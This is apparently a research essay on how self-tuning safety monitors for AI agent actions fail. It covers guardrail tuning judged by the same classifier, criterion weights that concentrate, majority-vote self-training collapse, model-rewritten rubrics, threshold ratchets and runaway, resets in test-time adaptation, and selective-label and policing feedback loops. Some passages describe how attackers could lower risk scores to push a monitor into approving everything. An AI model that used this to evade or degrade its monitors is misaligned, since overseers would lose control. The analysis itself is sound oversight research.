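In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) automatically selected guardrail configurations for a language model. Each configuration turned four safety instructions on or off and set a classifier, which could replace harmful answers with a fixed refusal, to one of three modes. Abdulkadir tested the 48 possible configurations on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules) and 50 harmless requests. Optuna, a standard search program, could find similarly good configurations with about a tenth of the evaluations.

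The same classifier decided which answers to block and which final answers to count as harmful. By its count, 98% of jailbreaks succeeded with no filter or safety instructions, and about 90% succeeded with the filter on. Abdulkadir acknowledges that if the classifier consistently mislabels some behavior, "both the filter and the metrics will share that blind spot". He recommends having a separate model or human reviewers grade the results.

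The names of the filter modes also appear to be the wrong way round. "Mild" mode blocks an answer if the classifier's estimated probability of harm is 0.5 or more, while "strict" mode blocks only at 0.8 or more, so an operator who picked strict mode for its name would get less protection. The counted jailbreak success rate is consistent with this, at 88% to 90% across the mild configurations and 90% to 94% across the strict ones.

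The 90% figure is suspicious. In mild mode, the filter has already replaced every answer that the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher with a refusal. Abdulkadir doesn't state the cutoff for counting a final answer as harmful, but 0.5 is the usual choice for a two-way classifier. If he used it, no original answer that passed the filter could count as harmful, so all 45 of the "successful" jailbreaks must have been refusals. The classifier probably scores the prompt together with the answer, so a jailbreak prompt followed by a refusal still scores as harmful. This would also explain why it counted 22% of the harmless requests as harmful in mild mode.

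If that is right, the attack success rate mostly measures how alarming the prompts look. A search that used it would barely reward blocking a jailbreak, and could favor safety instructions that only led the model to word harmful answers in a way the classifier misses. Reading the 50 final answers would be enough to find out.

Even with a good judge, 50 prompts are too few to rank similar configurations. Without safety instructions, the "strict" filter appeared to stop more malware than the "mild" one, even though it was more lenient. Malware prompts succeeded 38% of the time with the strict filter and 44% with the mild one, a difference of three prompts.

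### How criterion weights concentrate

Tuning the weights by agreement can make a monitor less accurate while its own statistics improve. Suppose three criteria each vote to block or approve, and the monitor follows the side with more than half of the total weight. Each criterion is right 70% of the time, on safe and unsafe actions alike, and their errors are independent. With equal weights, the monitor is right whenever at least two criteria are right:

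0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

So the monitor is right 78.4% of the time. A criterion disagrees with the majority only if both others vote against it. The chance that it is right and both others are wrong is 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147. Each criterion therefore agrees with the majority 79% of the time.

Now suppose the outer loop gives more weight to criteria that agree with the monitor. After each batch of actions, it calculates aᵢ, the share of the monitor's verdicts that match criterion i's votes, and updates each weight wᵢ:

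new wᵢ = wᵢ × aᵢ / (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃)

As long as every weight is below one half, any two criteria can outvote the third, and the verdicts are the same as with equal weights. Once a criterion has more than half the weight, it decides every verdict alone, so it agrees with the monitor 100% of the time. The monitor's accuracy drops to 70%, and the other two criteria agree with its verdicts only 58% of the time. A leading criterion with 51% of the weight rises to 64% after one more update and 90% after four. Average agreement, weighted by the criteria's influence, climbs toward 100%, so the monitor appears in the log to be steadily improving.

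When the criteria are independent, only chance differences between batches can push one of them past half the weight, which would typically take a hundred or more batches of 200 actions. This happens much faster when criteria share errors. Suppose all three criteria are 70% accurate, but criteria 1 and 2 use the same base model and agree on 90% of actions, while criterion 3 is independent. The first two then agree with the verdicts 95% of the time, and the third only 63%. After five updates, criterion 3 has 6% of the weight and the other two have 47% each, so a small chance difference is enough to give one of them more than half the weight, and with it control of the verdicts.

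The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed, looks similar but uses true outcomes. In its standard form, all n criteria start with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves the weight of any criterion that turns out to be wrong. Whenever the combined verdict is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. After M wrong verdicts, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. If the best criterion has made m errors, its own weight is (1/2)^m, which can't be more than the total. Solving for M gives

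M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

If the best of three criteria makes 10 errors, the monitor makes at most 27, whatever order the cases come in. The proof depends on knowing when a verdict was wrong. If the monitor uses its own verdict in place of the outcome, no verdict counts as wrong, and the bound doesn't limit the number of real errors.

Even with true outcomes, the algorithm may not find the best possible weights. The bound compares the monitor only with its best single criterion, and the algorithm can still put most of the weight on one of three equally good criteria. With enough outside labels to estimate each criterion's accuracy, a designer could set the weights from those estimates, which would keep the three weights nearly equal and accuracy near 78.4%.

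More importantly, true outcomes let the monitor recover from bad weights. Suppose a criterion with 90% of the weight becomes no better than a coin flip, while the other two remain 70% accurate. If the outer loop calculates aᵢ from true outcomes, the failing criterion drops below half of the total weight after seven updates. If it calculates aᵢ from the monitor's own verdicts, the failing criterion still agrees perfectly with them and continues to gain weight.

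### Training on a model's own majority vote

Similar feedback can arise when developers train a language model on its own answers. In one common method, the model answers a question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most frequent answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

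Experiments have produced the same result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy peaked and then collapsed at about the time the model's reward suddenly rose. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on competition mathematics problems. The share of its answers that matched the majority answer quickly reached its ceiling, but accuracy leveled off without a comparable gain.

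The method sometimes works. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority-vote rewards succeeded only for models specialized in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved at science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps. One plausible reason is that a specialized model's most common answer is usually right, so reinforcing it does little harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled. For self-tuning to work, a monitor's verdicts would likewise have to be mostly right to begin with, including on unsafe actions, and checking that requires outside labels.

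### Criteria that a model rewrites

A language model can also rewrite the criteria themselves. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examines 20 series of revisions to rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. It covers three judge models, and 8 of the series have human labels. Rubrics drifted when a model reviewed them without labels, and the wording of the rubric affected the grades more than the choice of judge did. The paper warns that if a model revises the rubric for grading its own model family, the rubric can absorb that family's standards, even if nobody is training the model to produce high scores. It proposes checks that accept or reject each edit separately, so operators don't have to freeze the whole rubric.

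Rubrics can also put most of their weight on one criterion. *EvoLM* (2026) describes training a model to write rubrics, with a reward for criteria that widen the gap between a judge's scores for preferred and less preferred answers. In one mathematics example, the trained rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. This checks a known answer efficiently but ignores most of the reasoning. If the expected answer were wrong, the other 20% of the weight would be too small to offset the error. Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

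A model can also misjudge which version of a rubric is better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example in which a model compared the texts of two rubrics and preferred the one that led to a worse answer. An outer loop that asked a model to choose between two sets of safety criteria by reading them could make the same mistake.

There is also evidence that rubrics can improve without new labels. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated several rubrics for the same question and rewarded those that led to answers that also scored well under the others. The resulting evaluations agreed more closely with those based on experts' rubrics, including in subjects not used in training. In *SkillCoach* (2026), rubrics for judging how agents use their skills grew to cover 83.7% of the key points that people had identified, up from 71.6%. Another language model counted the points covered,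 so the exact size of the gain is less certain than if people had checked it.

Both studies used human references to check whether the revisions had helped. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) describes a system that uses such references in every round of revision. It grades student answers that people have already scored, looks for systematic differences from the human scores, and rewrites its grading instructions to correct them. A monitor could revise its criteria in the same way if people had labelled samples of both the actions it approved and those it blocked.

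## How thresholds drift when they are reset from past verdicts

A rule that makes small changes can still move a threshold a long way, because each update uses verdicts that the previous update helped to produce. Threshold drift is gradual movement of this kind that no change in the true risk justifies. Drift sometimes stops at a new level. If it keeps reinforcing itself until the monitor approves everything or blocks everything, it is called runaway.

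### A percentile rule that ratchets

Suppose an operator wants to block actions that look unusually risky compared with those the monitor normally approves. After each round of traffic, the outer loop sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the approved risk scores, the level that 95% of them fall below. The new threshold would have blocked only 5% of the actions just approved. In the next round, however, the monitor blocks actions that score above it, so the 95th percentile of the remaining approved scores is lower, and so is the next threshold.

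If the traffic stays the same and the scores are finely graded, each round approves 95% of what the previous round approved. A monitor that starts by approving everything therefore approves 0.95^n of actions after n rounds, which is 49% after 14 rounds, 36% after 20 and 10% after 45. The formula doesn't depend on how many actions are unsafe, so the monitor tightens just as fast when all its traffic is harmless.

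The threshold falls faster when scores are coarse. In the earlier log of 1,000 actions, where the only scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.6 blocks 100 actions. The 95th percentile of the approved scores is 0.5, so the first update lowers the threshold to 0.5, which blocks 200. The second update lowers it to 0.3, which blocks 400, and the third lowers it to 0.1, which blocks all 1,000.

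A similar rule can make the monitor steadily more lenient. If the outer loop sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the blocked scores, each round blocks only 95% of what the previous round blocked. A monitor that starts by blocking 10% of actions blocks 4.9% after 14 rounds and 3.6% after 20.

Calculating the percentile from all traffic, including blocked actions, stops both ratchets. But like the rule that always blocks the top 1%, it keeps the block rate the same however many actions are unsafe. At a 5% block rate, the monitor blocks 50 of every 1,000 actions. If 10 are unsafe, at least 40 of those blocks are false, and if 200 are unsafe, the monitor approves at least 150 of them. DreamGuard's method, which takes the percentile from runs known to be safe, lets the block rate rise when traffic becomes more dangerous. But if an operator refreshed the set of safe runs with whatever the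 monitor had recently approved, the first ratchet would start again.

### Estimating how common unsafe actions are

An outer loop can also use past verdicts to estimate what share of actions are unsafe, and then calculate a threshold from that share. This is reasonable in principle, because a monitor should probably block an ambiguous action if half of all actions are unsafe and approve it if only one in 10,000 is. Without ground truth, the obvious estimate is the share of recent actions that the monitor blocked.

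Communications engineers built receivers that work this way, and Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, showed mathematically how they can fail. Such a receiver repeatedly decides whether its noisy input contains a signal. It estimates how common signals are from the fraction of its past decisions that were "signal", and adjusts its next decisions to match. A series of wrong decisions makes the estimate worse, which leads to more wrong decisions. This feedback can run away, in which case the estimate converges to 0 or 1.

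Davisson and Schwartz showed that the probability of runaway is always above zero. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly the signal stands out. Below a critical ratio, runaway is certain. For higher ratios, they derived a tight bound on its probability by approximating the estimate's movements as a random walk with independent steps. They found that runaway is quite improbable even at moderate ratios. For a monitor, the equivalent of the signal-to-noise ratio is how well its risk scores separate unsafe actions from safe ones.

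In the basic version of the receiver, every past decision counts equally, so the estimate becomes harder to move as decisions accumulate. The thousandth decision can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Davisson and Schwartz also analyzed a version with exponential weighting, in which older decisions gradually lose influence. That version suits a monitor whose traffic changes, but its estimate never settles. If the newest verdict always has a weight of 1%, 230 approvals in a row cut the estimate to a tenth of its value, however long the monitor has been running.

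Later work on finding submarines by sound supports the more reassuring part of this analysis. In simulations, Stirling and Muir (*Decision-Directed Detection and Spectral Probability Estimation*, 1988) found that runaway was negligible when the receiver estimated only how common signals were, but that it did occur when the receiver also had to estimate their strength. Monitors that tune criterion weights as well as a threshold may run the same risk, since they too estimate several things from their own verdicts.

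### The mechanism in numbers

A small model shows where the critical point comes from. Suppose the risk scores of safe actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe actions follow the same distribution shifted up by d, so a larger d separates the two groups of scores better. The true share of unsafe actions is 10%, and the outer loop's estimate of it is q.

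The monitor should block an action if it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. At a score of s, the unsafe distribution is e^(ds − d²/2) times as high as the safe one. The two possibilities are equally likely when q × e^(ds − d²/2) = 1 − q, and solving for s gives

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − q)/q) / d

A lower q gives a higher, more lenient threshold. After each round, the outer loop replaces q with the share of actions that the monitor blocked:

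next q = 0.9 × P(Z ≥ threshold) + 0.1 × P(Z ≥ threshold − d)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term is the false blocks and the second is the correct ones. In the table, every monitor starts with the correct estimate, q = 0.1.

| d | AUROC | Actions blocked, first round | Actions blocked, eventually | Unsafe actions caught, first round | Unsafe actions caught, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
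| 1 | 0.76 | 0.8% | almost none | 4% | almost none |
| 2 | 0.92 | 6.2% | 1.2% | 46% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 78% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 9.8% | 9.7% | 93% | 93% |

With d = 1, the monitor fails almost immediately. Its threshold jumps from 2.70 to 5.37 after one update, and it then blocks fewer than one action in a million. With d = 2, the decline is slower: the monitor blocks 6.2% of actions in the first round, 4.4% in the second, 3.5% in the third and 1.7% in the tenth. This monitor has a respectable AUROC of 0.92, and its first threshold made as few errors as any threshold could, but self-tuning still eliminates three quarters of its catches.

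The estimate falls because it is based on the number of blocks, which is lower than the number of unsafe actions. With d = 2, the monitor starts by catching 46 of the 100 unsafe actions in every 1,000 and wrongly blocking 16 of the 900 safe ones. That makes 62 blocks, so the next estimate is 6.2% instead of 10%. The lower estimate raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more unsafe actions.

### Where the estimate can settle

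The outer loop's estimate stops moving at a fixed point, where it equals the share of actions the monitor blocks. A fixed point is stable if small errors shrink from one round to the next, and unstable if they grow. With d = 4, the fixed point at 9.7% is very stable. An estimate of 5% leads the monitor to block 9.2% of actions, and an estimate of 20% leads it to block 10.4%, so either error nearly disappears in one round.

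Approving everything is also a stable fixed point, for every value of d. As q approaches zero, the threshold rises, and the blocked share eventually shrinks faster than q because a normal distribution thins out quickly at high scores. Blocking everything is stable for the same reason. The important questions are whether there is a safe, stable fixed point between these extremes and how far the estimate must stray before it stops returning to it.

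With d = 2, there is a stable fixed point at 1.2% and an unstable one at 0.4%. If the estimate falls below 0.4%, it tends to keep falling to zero. Suppose the outer loop recalculates q from each batch of 1,000 actions. If the estimate starts at exactly 1.2%, about one batch in 500 would contain three blocks or fewer, enough to push it below 0.4%. The real risk is higher because the loop corrects only about a tenth of a smaller error per round, so several errors can add up.

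If d is less than about 1.99, the estimate no longer settles at an intermediate value. At d = 1.9, where the AUROC is still 0.91, the estimate falls to zero. At d = 1, any starting estimate below about 75% ends with the monitor approving everything, and any higher one ends with it blocking everything. This matches Davisson and Schwartz's finding that runaway is certain below a critical ratio and happens above it only through bad luck.

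With d = 4, the estimate runs away only if it drops below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is practically impossible with large batches. But a small batch of 50 actions contains no blocks about 0.6% of the time. The outer loop then sets q to zero, the formula gives an infinite threshold, and the monitor never blocks anything again.

The critical separation is higher when unsafe actions are rarer, as they usually are in practice. If only 1% of actions are unsafe, the monitor with d = 2 no longer settles. It blocks 0.15% of actions in the first round and 0.013% in the second, and the share keeps falling toward zero. With d = 3, the share of unsafe actions it catches falls from 49% to 37% before the estimate settles.

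### What the model leaves out

The formula treats a false approval and a false block as equally bad. Few operators would, and weighting them differently can reverse the direction of drift. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false block, the monitor should block whenever 9q × e^(ds − d²/2) is at least 1 − q. With d = 2, 10% of actions unsafe and a correct starting estimate, it blocks 23% of actions in the first round, most of them safe. The outer loop then raises its estimate of the unsafe share to 23%, which lowers the threshold. The monitor blocks 37% in the next round, then 48%, and settles at about 85%. Weighting false approvals more heavily can therefore make a monitor drift toward blocking nearly everything, when equal weights and the same scores would make it drift toward approving nearly everything.

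The model also assumes normal distributions. If some unsafe actions score far above any safe one, the monitor will keep blocking them, and the estimate can't fall below their share of the traffic. This prevents complete runaway, but the monitor may still miss nearly all of the less obvious unsafe actions. Attackers who learn to lower their actions' scores would reduce d and could push a stable monitor below the critical point.

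Finally, the model uses the same mix of actions in every round, but a monitor's verdicts can change which actions agents and attackers propose next. The model also assumes that the outer loop has exact information about how safe and unsafe actions score, which in practice requires outside labels.

### Correcting the estimate

With that knowledge, an outer loop can do better than counting blocks. If the monitor blocks a share T of unsafe actions and a share F of safe ones, then the total share blocked is b = qT + (1 − q)F. Solving for q gives

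q = (b − F) / (T − F)

With d = 2, the first round has b = 6.22%, T = 46.07% and F = 1.79%, and the formula returns the correct 10%. *An improved decision-directed detector* (Kazakos and Davisson, 1980) presents better algorithms for receivers that know the score distribution for each possible signal. As decisions accumulate, the algorithms' bias disappears and their estimates approach the true shares faster. *A new decision-directed algorithm for nonstationary priors* (Stirling and Morf, 1984) extends decision-directed estimation to signals that become more or less common over time.

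Correcting the bias makes the estimate noisier, because the formula divides by T − F, which is always less than 1. With d = 2, random error in the blocked share is multiplied by 2.3, so an estimate from 1,000 actions has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. With d = 1, the multiplier is 24 and the standard error is 6.7 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless for a share of 10%. Stirling and Muir point out the same trade-off, and left the correction out of their detector because the integrals took too much computation.

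The correction also fails if T and F are out of date. Suppose a new kind of attack lowers the share of unsafe actions that the monitor catches from 46% to 20%, but the outer loop still uses 46%. The monitor now blocks 3.6% of actions, and the formula estimates that 4.1% are unsafe, although the true share is still 10%. The outer loop then raises the threshold when the monitor is missing more attacks.

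Another option is to break the feedback loop. In *Uncoded Binary Signaling through Modulo AWGN Channel* (2021), a receiver first decides which symbol was sent using a rule that doesn't depend on how common each symbol is. It uses those decisions and the rule's known error rate to estimate how common each symbol is, before applying a second rule that takes the estimates into account. A monitor could similarly keep one fixed threshold for counting and a separate, adjustable one for blocking. Its estimates might still be wrong, but an error in one round would no longer cause a larger error in the next.

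An outer loop can also use the scores and ignore the verdicts. In the model, the average score of all actions is q × d, so dividing the average by d estimates q. With d = 1 and 1,000 actions, this estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, half that of the corrected count. Stirling and Muir call rules of this type "feed-forward". Under suitable conditions, and if the share of signals stays constant, such rules eventually perform as well as if the receiver had known the share from the start. Rules that feed back decisions have no such guarantee, because they can always run away. But decision feedback is much simpler to run, and can be the only practical choice when the share changes over time.

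The simplest protection is to limit how far the estimate can move. Stirling and Muir suggest this as a way to reduce or eliminate runaway, and some heart devices similarly limit their self-adjusting thresholds. In the model with d = 2, keeping q from falling below 5% raises the share of unsafe actions the monitor eventually catches from 11% to 32%. With d = 1, the monitor eventually catches less than 1% under the same limit. In both cases the estimate reaches the limit and stays there.

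### Image classifiers that learn from their own predictions

The largest experiments on this kind of feedback come from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting itself during use, without labels. This is meant to help it handle conditions missing from its training data, such as fog or a dirty lens. A typical method, Tent, changes a small part of the network so that its predictions become more confident. These systems adjust thousands of parameters rather than one threshold, but they also use their own output as evidence about the right answer.

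*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) explains why training a classifier to make confident predictions can go wrong. The classifier can trivially meet that goal by giving every image the same label with complete certainty. The training signal is then zero, so further training can't correct it.

In their results, a classifier trained on its own predicted labels as it worked through 15 kinds of image damage in sequence. It made fewer errors than an unadapted copy on the first nine kinds, so anyone checking it during that period would have concluded that self-training worked. On the ninth, frost, its error rate was 45.7%, compared with 54.2% for the copy. The rate jumped to 93.8% on the tenth, fog, and stayed above 98% for the remaining five. Even on brightened images, which are relatively easy, it was wrong 98.5% of the time, compared with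 26.4% for the copy.

Short tests can therefore be misleading. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports no collapse in any of three methods over a stream of 256 batches. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise even rose, from 74.4% the first time the noise appeared to 76.4% the second time. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used much longer streams of 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches, in which one kind of damage gradually turned into another. They counted a method as collapsed if it became less accurate than the unadapted model.

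| Method | Accuracy, shorter test | Accuracy, long test of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Adjusting to input statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ETA with a reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was the best of the earlier methods on the shorter test but one of the worst on the long one. CoTTA collapsed even though, as a safeguard, it restores a random 0.1% of its parameters at every step. EATA, which penalizes moving the parameters away from their original values, did not collapse here, but it did with a different type of network, where it scored 38.5% and the original model scored 42.0%.

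The method in the second row updates the average and spread of the network's internal signals to match the incoming images, without using the model's predictions. It gained less than the best methods but never collapsed. This matters for monitors because, in these experiments, adapting to changes in the input was fairly safe, and the collapses came from methods that also learned from their own answers.

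### Why resets work and what they cost

Press and colleagues got the highest accuracy in both tests by using ETA and restoring the model's original parameters every 1,000 batches, which discarded everything it had learned. This works because adaptation raises accuracy quickly, then lowers it more slowly. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches. On separate test data, resthe intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches gave similar accuracy (46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000), but resetting every 125 batches reduced it to 42.1%.

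Press and colleagues also looked for warning signs. The model's parameters grew steadily larger during adaptation, but they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so the sharp growth came too late to serve as an alarm.

Resets would help the monitor with d = 2 less. Without them, it eventually catches 11% of unsafe actions. Returning q to the correct 10% every five rounds would raise the average to 32%, but a fixed threshold would catch 46%. The image classifiers gained from adapting between resets because their inputs had changed, but when the traffic hasn't changed, resets can only limit the damage from tuning.

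Resets on a fixed schedule also discard useful adaptation. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), accuracy drops sharply after each reset. Several recent methods therefore try to reset only when a model is failing. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measure how strongly a model's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they reset more layers when the rise is larger.

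On the hardest of the long tests, adaptive resets that restored only some layers raised the accuracy of a method called ROID from 12.5% without resets to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets on a fixed schedule. On the easy and medium tests, adaptive resets improved ROID by about two points, while scheduled resets made it slightly worse. Both the adaptive timing and the partial restoration contributed. In a smaller comparison where the full method scored 21.4%, accuracy fell to 17.2% with a fixed schedule and to 16.0% with every layer restored.

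*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the whole model when the uncertainty of its predictions changes abruptly. On the medium test, this averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for scheduled resets, and most of the gain came when conditions changed fastest. Partial resets averaged 41.7% in the main results but 44.3% in a follow-up test, so the evidence on them is unclear. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) instead bases its trigger on how much the model's uncertainty changes when parts of an image are erased, on the theory that a model close to collapse reacts more sharply.

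Not every study favors resets. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also tested ROID on the hardest level with two types of network and got the opposite result for one of them. The table compares its accuracies with those of Lim and colleagues.

| Study and network | Original model | No resets | Scheduled resets | Adaptive resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
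| Lim and colleagues, vision transformer | 14.8% | 14.3% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring*, ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring*, vision transformer | 13.4% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

The paper attributes the harm in the last row to restoring a model that performs badly under these conditions. It acknowledges that this can't be the full explanation, because the original ResNet-50 was much worse and adaptive resets still helped it. The length of the test probably matters too. The streams contained 50,000 images instead of 7.5 million, so a model without resets had less time to collapse. But 50,000 images in the stated batches of 64 make only 782 updates, too few for one scheduled reset, so the description of the set-up may contain an error. The paper also mentions a run of 3,128 batches, which would be about 200,000 images,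 still far fewer than in the original test.

The paper's method relies less on the original model when that model is uncertain about the current images, but it can't detect when the model is confidently wrong. A monitor has the same weakness if its first configuration misses a type of attack, because every reset restores that gap.

Resets also need outside information. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval of 1,000 batches by measuring accuracy on labelled images, and Lim and colleagues used labelled data to choose their trigger's settings. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested CoTTA's random restoration and found that the best restoration rate varied between datasets. Tuning the rate on one dataset gave only marginal gains, and substantial gains required tuning with the labels for every test.

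Triggers based on concentrated predictions may also miss drift in a safety monitor. Lim and colleagues note that, without labels, concentrated predictions could mean either that the model is collapsing or that most of the images belong to a few classes. They reduced this problem by comparing the concentration with its recent average, and found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy. A safety monitor, however, may correctly approve 99% of actions. If it drifts to approving 99.9%, its verdicts become only slightly more concentrated, although it may have stopped catching most unsafe actions. If the drift is slow, the recent average will shift too, so the comparison may not trigger a reset.

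*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing the model on a separate, balanced set of images. The set holds one image per class, at first an artificial one generated from the original model and later a real one that the model has confidently assigned to that class. The method periodically reclassifies these images and restores the original model if too many receive the same label. The mix of incoming images doesn't directly affect this check. In 100 runs on foggy images, the method never collapsed, while some other recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of runs.

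The stored labels come from the model itself, so the check can detect a model that gives every image the same answer, but not a mistake the model made when it stored an image. An operator could build a stronger check for a monitor from actions that people have already confirmed as safe or unsafe. Rescoring those actions after every update would show whether the new threshold still blocks the unsafe ones, even if nearly all live traffic is harmless.

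## How verdicts change the cases that arrive next

A monitor's verdicts can change events outside the monitor as well as its settings, which affects what it logs later. When it blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Agents and users also change what they submit in response to verdicts. If a warning prevents harm, the log won't contain the harm that would have shown the warning was correct.

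### Blocked actions have no outcomes

Suppose an operator eventually learns whether each approved action was safe, and finds that 20 of the 900 approved actions in the earlier log were unsafe. Of the 91,001 combinations that fit the log, only 101 remain, one for each possible number of unsafe actions among the 100 blocked ones. But recall could still be anything from 0%, if every block was a mistake, to 83%, if none was.

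Learning theorists call this situation apple tasting, because a person sorting apples finds out whether one is rotten only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a formal model in which a learner sorts cases into two classes and sees the true answer only when it chooses one particular class. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives the example of spam filtering, where people notice spam in their inbox but rarely look through the messages the filter removed. The paper proves that any class of rules learnable with full feedback, in the easiest standard setting, is also learnable by a deterministic algorithm with this one-sided feedback.

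A learner can still learn from one-sided feedback, but only if it sometimes accepts cases it predicts are probably bad to find out their true labels. A monitor that blocks everything above its threshold never does this. The theory also assumes that every accepted case reveals its true label immediately, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months.

When a monitor sees outcomes only for the commands it approves, mistaken blocks can last much longer than mistaken approvals. Suppose an outer loop approves the first ten commands of each new type. If two or more are unsafe, it blocks that type from then on, and otherwise it keeps approving and counting. A type that is unsafe 5% of the time has a 9% chance of being blocked after the first ten, and the monitor then collects no evidence that could reverse the decision. A type that is unsafe 20% of the time has a 38% chance of remaining approved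 at that point, but the monitor continues to see its outcomes and can correct the mistake.

When a decision determines which outcomes are observed, statisticians call the resulting gap in the data selective labels. In bail cases, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lenders likewise never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

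Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Detained defendants, for example, appear in court only because they are in custody. Blocked actions are just as easy to misread. An operator will calculate a precision of 0% if they count every blocked action as harmless because no harm followed, and 100% if they count every one as a stopped threat.

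### Patrols and recorded crime

The best-known analysis of such a loop concerns police patrols. In the 2010s, Los Angeles and other US cities used PredPol, a program that predicted the locations of future crimes from records of past ones. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland and found that it would repeatedly send police back to the same neighborhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used a simple model to explain why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

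An urn holds red balls for region A and black balls for region B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and an officer patrols the matching region. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in too. The mix of balls therefore records the crimes found and sets the odds of which region is patrolled next.

Even if both regions have the same crime rate and should get equal patrols, the split settles at a random level. When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one region.

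Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime even slightly more often in one region than in another, that region's share of the patrols approaches 100%. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in region A and 11% of the time in region B. With equal patrols, B produces 52.4% of the new records, which matches its share of the crime. But those records increase B's share of the patrols, which increases its share of the next records, and so on.

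That result describes the very long run. In the model, ignoring chance, B's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. The process is much faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Using Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, the busier region received all the patrols, although its correct share was 57%.

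Crime reports from residents help because they don't depend on where officers go. If the model weights these reports and the crimes that patrols discover equally, it sends 60% of patrols to the busier region, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both regions.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct crime counts for uneven patrols. If a region gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, since most of them reflect the extra patrols. Suppose two regions both have a crime rate of 10%, and one gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers find 90 crimes there and 10 in the other region. Discarding 90% of the 90 leaves 9, and discarding 10% of the 10 also leaves 9, so the corrected counts are equal. When they filtered PredPol's input this way, its predictions were still noisy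 but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

A self-tuning monitor can't use this method to correct for blocked actions unless the operator has a random sample of them checked. The method needs every kind of case to have some chance of producing a record, as even a rarely patrolled region does. An action above a fixed threshold is always blocked, so without that sampling it has no chance of producing one.

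A survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), describes a 2019 algorithm that avoids the runaway loop without knowing the true crime rates, under simplifying assumptions. But reported crime proved a weaker safeguard than the urn model suggests. In its review of the field, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. It also cites a 2018 randomized trial that found no evidence of racial bias in arrests when software rather than analysts chose the patrol areas, although the trial didn't test the effects of long-term use.

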